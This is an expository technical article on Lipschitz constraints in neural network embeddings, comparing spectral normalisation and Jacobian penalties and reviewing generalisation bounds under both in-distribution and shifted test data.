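# Lipschitz constraints on neural network embeddings: spectral normalisation and Jacobian penalties compared as aids to generalisation

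## The Lipschitz constant of a feature map

A neural network classifier usually has two parts. The first, which contains most of the layers, is the embedding, or feature map, φ. It turns an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into a list of numbers z = φ(x), called the feature vector. The second part, the head h, is much simpler and is often a single matrix multiplication. It turns z into one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The whole classifier is f = h ∘ φ, which applies φ first and then h.

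The Lipschitz constant of the embedding is the most it can stretch any distance between inputs. Formally, L_φ is the smallest number L such that

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. If L_φ = 5, two photographs that lie 0.1 apart can end up at most 0.5 apart as feature vectors. Researchers limit this number in the hope that the network will err less on new data. A function that cannot change quickly has less room to fit the accidents of its training sample, and an unfamiliar input close to a familiar one has to receive similar features. Two ways of imposing the limit are spectral normalisation, which acts on the network's weights, and the Jacobian penalty, which acts on slopes at sampled inputs.

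The definition covers every possible pair of inputs, including images of pure static that no camera would produce. The local Lipschitz constant is the same quantity restricted to a small region, such as a ball around one photograph, and it can be far smaller than the global constant. Both are hard to compute. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) note in their systematic review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, so people use upper bounds and samples.

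### Slopes, singular values and two matrix norms

A small step v from an input x changes the features of a differentiable embedding by about J(x)v. Here J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of feature i with respect to input coordinate j. A matrix stretches certain perpendicular directions by factors σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, called its singular values. The largest, σ₁, is the spectral norm ‖J‖₂, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. The Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which equals √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

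The spectral and Frobenius norms of a Jacobian J satisfy ‖J‖₂ ≤ ‖J‖_F ≤ √r ‖J‖₂, where r is the number of nonzero singular values, and they can differ widely. A Jacobian that scales 100 perpendicular directions by 1 each and maps the rest to zero has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 10. If it instead scales one direction by 10 and maps all perpendicular directions to zero, both norms are 10.

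On a convex domain, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, the Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm the Jacobian reaches (strictly, its supremum). To see this, walk from x to x′ in a straight line and add up the changes:

φ(x′) − φ(x) = ∫₀¹ J(x + t(x′ − x)) (x′ − x) dt.

If every Jacobian along the way has a spectral norm of at most K, the right-hand side is at most K‖x′ − x‖, so L_φ ≤ K. Conversely, a tiny step from any x in the direction that J(x) stretches most moves the features by almost σ₁ times the length of the step, so L_φ is at least ‖J(x)‖₂ at every x. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so they have kinks where no derivative exists. Luo and colleagues handle these with generalised gradients, which take the limits of slopes at nearby points.

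If the set of inputs is not convex, the Lipschitz constant of φ on it can exceed the largest slope at any input. Suppose the inputs are numbers in two clumps, one from 0 to 1 and the other from 1.1 to 2.1, and φ is 0 on the lower clump and 1 on the upper. The slope is zero at every input, yet two inputs only 0.1 apart get features 1 apart, so the constant on this data is 10. Natural photographs fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, and small slopes at all of them don't limit how much φ can change between them. *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints* (Rosca, Weber and colleagues, 2020) therefore gives a version for data sets, taken from earlier work, that uses the largest Jacobian over the convex hull of the inputs, the smallest convex set that contains them all.

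### From layers to networks

If f stretches distances by at most a factor of L_f and g by at most L_g, then g ∘ f stretches them by at most L_g L_f. Applying this rule layer by layer gives the product bound, an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. The bound is often loose because the direction that one layer stretches most need not map to the direction that the next layer stretches most.

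The constants of the common building blocks, mostly as Luo and colleagues give them, are these:

| Layer | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| Linear or convolutional | Spectral norm of the matrix that performs the operation |
| ReLU, tanh | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1/4 |
| Softmax | 1/2 |
| GELU | About 1.13 |
| Residual block x + g(x) | At most 1 + L_g |
| Batch normalisation with fixed statistics | Largest value of \|scale\| / √(variance + ε) over the features |
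| Layer normalisation | No finite bound as the input's standard deviation goes to 0 |
| Dot-product self-attention | Finite on any bounded region, infinite over all inputs |

Earlier papers gave the sigmoid and the softmax a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the review corrects both values. Ten residual blocks in a row, each with L_g = 1, give a product bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Standard transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, are built around self-attention, so they have no global Lipschitz constant to limit unless the inputs are bounded or the attention layer is changed.

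Batch normalisation divides each feature by its spread in the training data, so its slope is large where the spread is small, as *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) points out. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) reports that the constant of a network with these layers can grow exponentially with depth. Yet researchers rarely include them in the global constant, according to *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023). Conventions also differ for max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window of an image. The Gram-iteration paper uses a higher bound when windows overlap, because a pixel can then count more than once, while *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) always uses 1. A published constant is therefore hard to interpret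 without knowing which layers it includes.

### Errors, margins and kinds of shift

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the weights that minimise the average loss on the training sample. It is the baseline for every method discussed here. R_S(f) is the average loss on the n training examples, and R(f) is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same distribution. The generalisation gap is R(f) − R_S(f). A small gap is no use if both losses are large, as they can be for a constant function, which has almost no gap.

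The margin, m(x) = f_y(x) − max f_j(x) over j ≠ y, is the score of the correct class y minus the highest score among the other classes, and it is positive when the prediction is correct. If the whole classifier has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by δ changes the difference between two scores by at most √2·L‖δ‖. A perturbation shorter than m(x)/(√2·L) therefore cannot change a correct prediction, and this bound depends on L only through its ratio with the margin.

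Under distribution shift, the training data follow a joint distribution p(x, y) of inputs and labels, and the data in deployment follow a different one, q(x, y). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes the standard cases. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, q(x) ≠ p(x), but the distribution of labels given the input does not, q(y|x) = p(y|x). A vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night, an example from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), faces this kind of shift. In label shift, the class frequencies change, q(y) ≠ p(y), but the distribution of inputs within each class does not, q(x|y) = p(x|y), as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. In concept shift, the relationship between inputs and labels changes, q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x), so the same input can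 have a different correct label.

The class-conditional inputs q(x|y) can also change, so that members of a class look different from before. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, describe such cases by splitting an input into core features, which belong to the label, and attributes a, such as the background, which do not. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(y|x) = [P(x_core|y) / P(x_core)] · [P(a|y, x_core) / P(a|x_core)] · P(y).

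Only the attribute factor and the class factor P(y) change in their scheme. An attribute may be rare in training and common in use, or missing from training. A spurious correlation inflates the attribute factor in training, so the attribute predicts the label there but not after the shift. *Mind the GAP* (2024) notes that in chest X-rays the label can correlate with the patient's age, the scanning position or even the font of the text on the image. Waterbirds, a standard test set, pairs land birds and water birds with land and water backgrounds. Of its 4,795 training images, 3,498 belong to the most common pairing and 56 to the rarest, so a classifier that relies on the background does well in training. The definition of L_φ does not distinguish the bird from the background, and a spurious feature can vary as smoothly as a useful one.

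Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual definition of concept shift, a change in p(y|x), fails when new inputs fall where the training distribution has no mass. If night images never occur in training, the training distribution doesn't determine p(y|x) for them, so we can't say whether it has changed. Their definition pairs new inputs with nearby training inputs and compares the labels in each pair, so it depends on the distance between inputs. They also allow x to be a learned representation instead of the raw input. This choice matters because an embedding that maps a cyclist at night and a signpost by day to the same z can turn a pure covariate shift in x into a concept shift in z.

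The task is called domain adaptation when some data from the new distribution are available for training, and domain generalisation when none are and the network must learn from several known environments to do well on an unseen one.

### The constant means nothing on its own

Multiplying any embedding φ by a number c > 0 and dividing the head's input by c leaves the output unchanged, since h(cφ(x)/c) = h(φ(x)). Every score and error stays the same, on the training data and on any shifted data, but the embedding's Lipschitz constant changes from L_φ to cL_φ. With c = 1/1000, a constant of 300 becomes 0.3, and a linear head absorbs the change by multiplying its weights by 1,000. The squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian falls by a factor of a million, so a penalty on it can drop to almost zero without changing any prediction.

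Something outside the embedding has to fix its scale. A limit on the head's weights does this, because shrinking φ then also shrinks the scores. Noise of a fixed size in the features works too, because shrinking φ makes the noise larger relative to the embedding, which worsens predictions.

This problem appeared early in work on auto-encoders, networks whose encoder compresses an input into features and whose decoder rebuilds the input from them. *Learning invariant features through local space contraction* (2011) added the squared Frobenius norm of the encoder's Jacobian to the training loss. The encoder could reduce this penalty by shrinking its features while the decoder scaled them back up. The remedy was to tie the weights, making the decoder's matrix the transpose of the encoder's, so that neither could shrink alone. *Representation Learning* (2012) states that the weights are tied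 to avoid degenerate solutions, and according to *Implicit Density Estimation by Local Moment Matching to Sample from Auto-Encoders* (2012), the method's success depends strongly on tying them.

Constraining the head as well does not limit which decisions a classifier can make, because those depend only on which score is largest. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, observe that dividing the scores of any classifier with constant L by L gives a classifier that has a constant of at most 1 and makes the same decisions. They trained a network with a guaranteed constant of 1 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, after replacing the labels with random ones, and it reached 99.96% accuracy. A network can fit random labels only by memorising the examples, so the constraint did not prevent memorisation.

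The effect of the constraint in such a network depends on the loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, treats larger scores as greater confidence, and Béthune and colleagues show that multiplying the scores by a temperature τ before the loss has the same effect as multiplying the permitted constant by τ. A required margin works in a similar way. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) gives a Lipschitz constant of 2/γ in the scores for the γ-margin loss, which gives full credit only when the correct class wins by γ. As a function of the input, that loss has a constant of at most 2L/γ, so halving both L and γ leaves the bound unchanged.

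Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant during training can change what it learns in ways that rescaling the finished network cannot undo. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, note that dividing the scores by T divides both the margin m(x) and the constant L by T, so the guaranteed radius m(x)/(√2·L) does not change. They then looked for the scale at which a network's confidence best matches its accuracy. A finished network with constant 1 needed its scores multiplied by about 1.85, but among networks trained under different limits, the best limit was about 32. They attribute the difference mainly to the lower accuracy of the network with constant 1.

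The units of the input also matter. Rosca and colleagues trained a small network to separate two interleaved half-moons of points. The network fitted them poorly when its Lipschitz constant was limited to 1, but much better when the limit was raised to 10 or the data were rescaled.

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by an estimate of its spectral norm throughout training, which gives every linear layer a Lipschitz constant of about 1. The estimate comes from power iteration, which involves repeated multiplication by the matrix. This method limits the product bound, which holds over the whole input space, including regions that contain no data. The Jacobian penalty adds to the training loss a multiple of ‖J(x)‖_F² averaged over sampled inputs, usually replaced by a random estimate that takes less computation. It penalises the slopes of the whole embedding without constraining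 each layer separately, but it constrains those slopes directly only at the sampled inputs.

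## Proofs for test data from the training distribution

If a classifier fits its training sample and new data come from the same distribution, a small Lipschitz constant can guarantee a small generalisation gap. Some proofs are based on the number of small regions of input space into which the data can fall, and others on the number of functions that a network with bounded weights can compute. All of them use the whole classifier's Lipschitz constant L, which is at most L_h·L_φ, so they require a limit on both the head and the embedding.

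### Covering the input space

The covering argument starts from the distance between the training examples and the decision boundary. In the setting of von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004), in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, there are two classes, +1 and −1, and the sign of a single function f gives the prediction. Among all functions with y·f(x) ≥ 1 at every training example, they look for the one with the smallest constant L. If s is a point on the boundary, then f(s) = 0 and

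1 ≤ |f(x) − f(s)| ≤ L‖x − s‖,

so every training example lies at least 1/L from the boundary. With several classes, the guaranteed radius r = γ/(√2·L) plays the same role.

Von Luxburg and Bousquet show that if f can be any Lipschitz function, one solution to their problem is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example. That rule does well where training examples are dense and badly where they are sparse. Von Luxburg and Bousquet suggest searching a smaller family of functions to avoid overfitting.

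Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, turned the protected ball into a bound on the gap. They divide the space of labelled examples into K cells before seeing the sample. Each cell holds a single label, and any two inputs in it lie at most r apart. If a test example lands in the same cell as a training example, the classifier must give both the same prediction, so it is right on both or wrong on both. The training and test errors can then differ only because some cells hold a larger or smaller share of the sample than of the distribution. A standard inequality for such counts limits the total discrepancy, and with probability at least 1 − δ

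|R(f) − R_S(f)| ≤ ε + M·√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n).

Here M is the largest possible loss, which is 1 for the error rate, and ε is the most the loss can differ between a training example and any other point in its cell. ε is 0 in the case just described. For a loss with Lipschitz constant c, ε is c times the width of a cell, so wider cells reduce K but increase ε. The proof doesn't assume that neighbouring inputs share a label, because a neighbour with a different label belongs to a different cell.

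The difficulty is the size of K. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, scale every input coordinate to lie between 0 and 1 and use cells 0.1 wide. With d coordinates and ten classes, that makes K = 10 × 10^d. Leaving out the small δ term, the bound falls to 0.1 only when n reaches about 139K:

| Input coordinates d | Cells K | Training examples for a bound of 0.1 |
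|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 140,000 |
| 5 | 1 million | 140 million |
| 10 | 10¹¹ | 1.4 × 10¹³ |
| 784 (28 × 28 pixels) | 10⁷⁸⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁷⁸⁷ |

MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 28 × 28 pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, dividing the 784-dimensional input space into cells with sides of 0.1 gives 10⁷⁸⁴ cells. Halving the Lipschitz constant L doubles r, the radius around each training image within which the prediction is guaranteed not to change. This allows cells twice as wide but still leaves about 10⁵⁴⁸ of them. Even the original count favours the classifier, because it assumes that r is at least 2.8, the diagonal of a cell with sides of 0.1.

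Real images do not fill the cube. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) assumes that they lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface that about (C/ρ)^k balls of radius ρ can cover, where C depends on the surface. The bound then grows as r^(−k/2), so for k = 10 halving L divides the bound by 32. *Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer, 2013) gets a similar dependence for any distance metric. It uses the doubling dimension, which measures how fast the number of balls needed to cover the data grows as the balls shrink. Both approaches remove the pixel count from the exponent, but a ten-dimensional surface that takes ten cells in each direction still needs the 1.4 × 10¹³ examples in the table.

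Kawaguchi and colleagues went further and replaced K under the square root with T, the number of cells that contain at least one training example. Their bound on the gap, for the error rate, is

ε + (√2 + 1)·√(T ln(2K/δ) / n) + 2T ln(2K/δ) / n.

On MNIST and the other image collections tested, T was far smaller than K. However, the bound also contains the logarithm of K/δ, which is about 1,800 with 10⁷⁸⁵ cells and δ = 0.05. For 60,000 examples, the terms after ε add up to less than 1 only if T is 3 or less. The ten digits occupy at least ten cells, so the bound on raw pixels gives no useful guarantee for MNIST.

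They also grouped images by their projections onto three random directions, which left fewer than 30 of 100 cells occupied. With those numbers, the terms after ε fall to about 0.16. But two images with the same projection can look completely different, so a small Lipschitz constant no longer keeps ε small.

A pre-trained embedding is a more natural way to form the cells. Kawaguchi and colleagues note that any fixed function may transform the data first. This allows an embedding trained on other data and then frozen, but not one learned from the same sample, because the cells must not depend on that sample. The number of cells then depends on the feature dimension, L_h/γ, and the spread of the features, which is at most L_φ times the spread of the inputs.

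Robustness of this kind is sufficient for a small gap, but *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) points out that a model can generalise well without coming from a robust algorithm. Xu and Mannor prove that a weaker form of robustness is both necessary and sufficient. It only requires the average loss on almost every fresh sample to stay close to the training loss, which is nearly the definition of generalising.

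### Slopes nearby or norms of weights

To apply the argument to a neural network, one needs a lower bound on the protected radius r. Sokolić and colleagues divide the score gap by an upper bound on the network's stretching, and they give a choice of four, in increasing order:

- the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian within the protected ball around the training example
- the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian over the convex hull of the inputs
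- the product of the layers' spectral norms
- the product of the layers' Frobenius norms

A bound that uses the product of Frobenius norms can be useless even when the product of spectral norms is small. Ten layers with orthogonal 100 × 100 matrices, which preserve all lengths, have a product of spectral norms of 1 and a product of Frobenius norms of 10¹⁰. The bound with the local Jacobian depends on the largest slope anywhere in the ball around the example, which a Jacobian penalty at the example itself does not limit.

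The theorem also multiplies the score gap by √2 where it should divide by √2. If f(x) = x in two dimensions, the input (1, 0) has a score gap of 1 and lies 0.71 from the boundary, but the formula of Sokolić and colleagues gives 1.41. The error affects the constant but not the dependence on the Jacobian.

### The spectrally normalised margin bound

The number of cells explodes because the set of all L-Lipschitz functions is huge in high dimension. A network of a given size can compute only some of them. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, count those functions instead, and their bound has no dimension in an exponent. For a network with D weight matrices A₁, …, A_D, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new data is at most

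(share of training examples with margin ≤ γ) + Õ( B·R/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) ),

where Õ hides constants and logarithms, B is the root-mean-square length of the training inputs, and

R = (∏ᵢ ρᵢ‖Aᵢ‖₂) · (∑ᵢ (‖Aᵢᵀ − Mᵢᵀ‖₂,₁ / ‖Aᵢ‖₂)^(2/3))^(3/2).

The product in R is the product bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, where ρᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of the nonlinear function after layer i. The sum corrects for the size of the matrices. Mᵢ is a reference matrix chosen in advance, usually zero, or the identity for a residual network, whose layers start close to the identity. The norm ‖·‖₂,₁ here adds up the lengths of the rows of Aᵢ − Mᵢ, and each row of Aᵢ contains the incoming weights of one unit. With Mᵢ = 0 and a layer of width W, the ratio in the sum ranges from 1, when only one unit has nonzero weights, to W, when the matrix is orthogonal.

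The proof replaces the infinitely many possible networks with a finite list that comes close to all of them on the training inputs. It first lists approximate versions of each weight matrix. An approximation error in layer i passes through the later layers, each of which can stretch it by at most a factor of its spectral norm, so the bound contains the product of these norms. The length of the list limits the networks' Rademacher complexity, which measures how well they can match random signs attached to the training examples. If they can't match random signs well, their training errors can't be far below their true errors.

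Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reached a similar result by adding random noise to the weights. If a network keeps its margins under a lot of noise, then many nearby networks would do equally well, and its weights need little precision to describe. The spectral norms again limit how far the noise can move the output. In place of R they have

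(∏ᵢ ρᵢ‖Aᵢ‖₂) · D · (∑ᵢ W‖Aᵢ − Mᵢ‖_F² / ‖Aᵢ‖₂²)^(1/2).

Bartlett and colleagues prove that the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues is never smaller than their own, apart from logarithmic factors. For D orthogonal layers of width W, both expressions equal D^(3/2)·W. If instead each layer has only one unit with nonzero weights, the expression of Neyshabur and colleagues is larger by a factor of √W.

Any bound of this type must include the product of spectral norms, because Bartlett and colleagues show that the Rademacher complexity of ReLU networks grows at least in proportion to the product they are allowed. Their lower bound does not settle whether the correction for matrix size is also unavoidable. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) report in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* that Neyshabur and colleagues suspected that Lipschitz continuity alone cannot guarantee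 generalisation. The counts of cells above support this suspicion, because a small Lipschitz constant with no other restriction leaves a set of functions whose size grows exponentially with dimension.

### Why the constant has to be divided by the margin

Multiplying the last weight matrix by 10 leaves every prediction and the ratio R/γ unchanged. However, a bound that contained only the Lipschitz constant would become ten times larger, and one that contained only the margin would become ten times smaller. Repeating the rescaling could push the margin-only bound towards zero even for a network with many test errors. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) uses this kind of rescaling to show that a margin bound without the product of norms is invalid.

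Training alone has a similar effect. When Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the network's Lipschitz constant (the product of spectral norms) kept growing after the difference between test and training error had levelled off, but the constant divided by the margin fell. Whether this ratio also predicts which of several networks will perform best is a separate empirical question.

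The ratio also explains how Béthune and colleagues' network could memorise random labels with a Lipschitz constant of 1. When two similar images have different random labels, the scores must change over a short distance, so at least one of the margins must be tiny. L/γ is therefore large even though L is small.

### Jacobians measured on the training data

The product bound can be very loose when successive layers stretch different directions. Suppose that the odd layers of a ten-layer ReLU network double the first coordinate and halve the second, while the even layers do the reverse. The network leaves positive inputs unchanged, so its Lipschitz constant on them is 1, but the product of its spectral norms is 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

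Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, avoid this problem. Their bound uses the lengths of the hidden-layer outputs and the norms of the Jacobians between layers, both measured on the training data. If these are small, the bound grows only polynomially with depth.

Such a proof is difficult because slopes measured at the training examples don't directly determine the slopes at new ones. Wei and Ma multiply the loss by factors that impose a penalty wherever a hidden output or a Jacobian grows too large. This augmented loss is Lipschitz everywhere, so the usual function-counting argument applies to it. It equals the original loss on the training data, where the measured quantities are small, and is at least as large elsewhere, so a bound on it also covers the original loss. The argument needs smooth activation functions because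 the Jacobian of a ReLU network can jump between two neighbouring inputs.

Wei and Ma's bound is the closest thing to a theoretical justification for a Jacobian penalty, but the match is only partial. The bound involves Jacobians from each layer to every later layer, while a penalty on the embedding's Jacobian covers only the path from the input to the features. A network can have a small Jacobian over that whole path but large ones between hidden layers, for example when one layer magnifies a signal and the next shrinks it.

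### Vacuous bounds and the doubt about uniform convergence

A bound on the error rate is vacuous if it exceeds 1, and the spectral bounds usually do. For example, ten orthogonal layers of width 1,000 are close to the best case for a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, yet they give R = 10^(3/2) × 1,000 ≈ 31,600. If the network has no bias terms, no margin can exceed √2·B, because the norm of the score vector cannot exceed that of the input. For B·R/(γ√n) to fall below 1, the training set would therefore need more than 500 million examples, even ignoring the hidden constants and logarithms. So driving every spectral norm to 1 does not produce a useful guarantee by itself.

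Low-rank weight matrices reduce the correction factor. If each matrix has at most r₀ nonzero singular values, the ratio in Bartlett and colleagues' sum is at most √(W·r₀). For r₀ = 10 and W = 1,000, this limit is 100 instead of 1,000, and the number of examples needed falls by a factor of 100, to about 5 million. Trained deep networks often have weight matrices of approximately low rank, so *Generalization Bounds for Rank-Sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) includes this effect in its analysis. In the regime most favourable to low rank, the number of examples its bound requires grows roughly as width × rank × depth². With the same width, depth and rank, that is about a million, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

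Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that sharper formulas may not be enough to explain generalisation. The spectral bounds are uniform convergence bounds, which limit the gap between training and true error for every function in a set at once. In their experiments on MNIST, the norms in such bounds grew so quickly with the number of training examples that the bounds increased while the test error fell.

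They also trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. It did well on fresh points. They then moved every training point straight onto the other sphere and swapped its label. The resulting sample is just as likely as the original, yet the network misclassified it. A uniform bound has to allow for the difference between the network's low true error and its high error on this sample, so it cannot be small. They also prove that, for a high-dimensional linear classifier, the bound is close to 1 even if it covers only functions that gradient descent finds.

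The mistakes in the spheres experiment lie only 0.1 from the training points. They occur because the network is smooth around those points, so its prediction stays the same where the correct label changes. They add little to the test error because a random test point in 1,000 dimensions almost never falls that close to a training point. For the same reason, a protected ball around each training example does little to explain why the network succeeds on new points.

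The objection does not rule out every use of uniform convergence. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020) shows that one can sometimes apply it to a surrogate classifier with similar errors and use the result to derive a bound for the trained one. But the objection does mean that tightening the constants may not be enough to fix a vacuous spectral bound.

### Fitting noise smoothly takes more parameters

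Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, ask how smooth a function can be if it fits noisy data. They consider labels with a random part that the input does not determine, and functions that fit the training labels more closely than this noise should allow. With n examples in d dimensions and a model with p parameters of reasonable size, any such function has, up to constants and logarithms,

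L ≥ √(nd/p).

The proof again relies on counting functions. In high dimension, a fixed L-Lipschitz function takes nearly the same value at almost all random inputs, with a typical deviation of about L/√d. This holds for Gaussian data, for points spread evenly over a sphere, and for mixtures of such distributions. The chance that the function fits the noise at all n examples is therefore about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can express roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit the noise only if p is at least about nd/L². Rearranging this gives the law.

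About n parameters are enough to fit n labels, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd, where d is the input dimension. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. With inputs of length about 1, a model with 60,000 parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of around 28 to fit noisy labels, a model with a million parameters around 7, and one with 47 million around 1. These figures treat all 784 pixels as independent directions, but real digits vary in far fewer, which lowers the requirement.

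A network below this size cannot fit the noise under a strict limit on its Lipschitz constant. That may well be desirable, but the theorem does not cover test error, and a large smooth network can satisfy the law and still generalise badly. Béthune and colleagues' network does not contradict the law, because the law measures fit against labels on a fixed scale, whereas their network only had to give the right class the highest score, by any margin.

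## Proofs for test data from a different distribution

When test data come from a different distribution, a small Lipschitz constant can still limit the increase in error if the new inputs lie close to old inputs of the same class. This closeness depends on the data and the distance measure, and constraining the network cannot change it.

### The transport bound

The Wasserstein-1 distance W₁(p, q) is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn the distribution p into q. Formally, it is the minimum of the average ‖x − x′‖ over all ways of pairing draws x from p with draws x′ from q. *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2017) also uses an equivalent definition, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein dual, in which W₁ is the largest difference between the average of f under p and its average under q, over all functions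 f with Lipschitz constant at most 1.

Take one class y, and let p_y and q_y be the distributions of its inputs in training and in use. Moving an input from x to x′ changes the features by at most L_φ‖x − x′‖. The head stretches that change by at most L_h, and the loss, as a function of the scores, by at most L_loss. Averaging over the best pairing of old and new inputs gives

(expected loss on q_y) ≤ (expected loss on p_y) + L_loss·L_h·L_φ·W₁(p_y, q_y).

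Averaging both sides over the classes, weighted by the new class frequencies q(y), bounds the loss on all the new data. The first term becomes the old loss reweighted to those frequencies. A pure label shift adds nothing to the bound beyond this reweighting, because the distribution of inputs within each class has not moved. A concept shift does count as movement. For example, if the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped, the inputs of the class "cat" would have to move to where the inputs of the class "dog" had been.

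The derivation requires every class in the new data to occur in training. It also requires the Lipschitz constants to hold between old and new inputs, so small slopes at the training inputs are not enough. Finally, the loss must be Lipschitz, which rules out the error rate because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary. The γ-margin loss, which falls steadily from 1 at margin 0 to 0 at margin γ, can replace it because it is never smaller than the error.

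Shen and colleagues prove a bound for the inputs as a whole instead of class by class. For two classes, a labelling rule that stays the same, and predictors with Lipschitz constant at most K,

target error ≤ source error + 2K·W₁(p, q) + λ,

where the source is the training distribution, the target is the new one, and the error is the average distance between prediction and label. The factor 2 arises because the difference between two K-Lipschitz predictors can change at a rate of up to 2K. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any one predictor in the family achieves. Nobody can measure it without target labels, and it can grow as K shrinks, because a flatter family may contain no predictor that fits both distributions. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport* (2016) had earlier proved a bound of this kind for functions in a kernel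 space, with distances measured in that space.

Whole-input distances can mislead when class frequencies change. Suppose two tight clusters lie a distance D apart and the share of the second rises from 10% to 90%. W₁ between the whole input distributions is about 0.8D, although no class has moved. Training an embedding to remove such a difference does harm. Shui, Wang and Gagné (2022), in *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization*, consider these same frequencies and an embedding that gives both environments the same overall feature distribution. A classifier that is perfect on the source then predicts the second class 10% of the time in the target, where 90% of examples belong to it, so its accuracy there is at most 20%. (Their text has "error" where it should have "accuracy".)

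The transport bound also applies to the features: the change in loss is at most L_loss·L_h times the W₁ distance between the old and new feature vectors of a class. That distance is at most L_φ·W₁(p_y, q_y), and much less if the embedding varies little in the directions in which the inputs moved. Shen and colleagues reduce the feature distance directly, using unlabelled target data. A critic network estimates W₁ between source and target features under a penalty that keeps its slope near 1, and the embedding is trained to lower that estimate. Over 12 transfers between categories of Amazon product reviews, their method averaged 82.4% accuracy, against 77.8% for training on the source alone and 82.2% for a method that only matches the features' covariances. The Lipschitz constraint in this experiment applies to the critic, so the result is not evidence that a smooth embedding helps.

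### Why pixel distances can make the bound empty

With the margin loss just described, the transport bound takes a simple form. The loss has a Lipschitz constant of √2·L/γ in the input, which is 1/r, where r is the guaranteed radius from the covering argument. So for each class

error on new data ≤ (margin loss on old data) + W₁(p_y, q_y)/r.

The second term is below 1 only if the inputs move less than r on average. But r is at most half the distance between any two training images of different classes that both have a margin of at least γ, because the balls of radius r around them cannot overlap. So for every classifier, however smooth, the bound is vacuous unless the average movement is less than half the distance between the closest such pair.

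A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If they run from 0 to 1 and dusk lowers each by 0.3, every image moves by 0.3 × √150,528 ≈ 116. The bound can then fall below 1 only if any two training images from different classes lie more than 233 apart, a typical difference of 0.6 in every value. Photographs of a cat and a dog on the same lawn are much closer than that. The bound grows with the distance in pixels whether or not the change matters to the task. A uniform darkening leaves the animals easy to recognise, and an embedding that subtracts the average brightness would not respond to it at all.

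Estimating the distance from samples is hard too. *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances* (2017) gives a target bound for Lipschitz predictors that has no term like λ and uses the distance between the source and target samples. However, a sample in d dimensions approaches its own distribution slowly. In the concentration inequality used there, the chance that the two are still at least s apart becomes small only once n·s^d is large, where n is the number of examples. For s = 0.5, ignoring constants, that takes about a thousand examples in ten dimensions and about 10²³⁶ in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST digit. This is a strong reason to measure the shift in a low-dimensional feature space, though the result then depends on which embedding supplies the features.

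### Gradient penalties as worst-case training

The transport bound also leads to a training method, which minimises the largest expected loss over all distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance ρ of the training sample. If the distribution of the data in use is within that distance, the expected loss on it cannot exceed the quantity that training minimised. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017) shows how this worst-case problem relates to ordinary training with a penalty on slopes.

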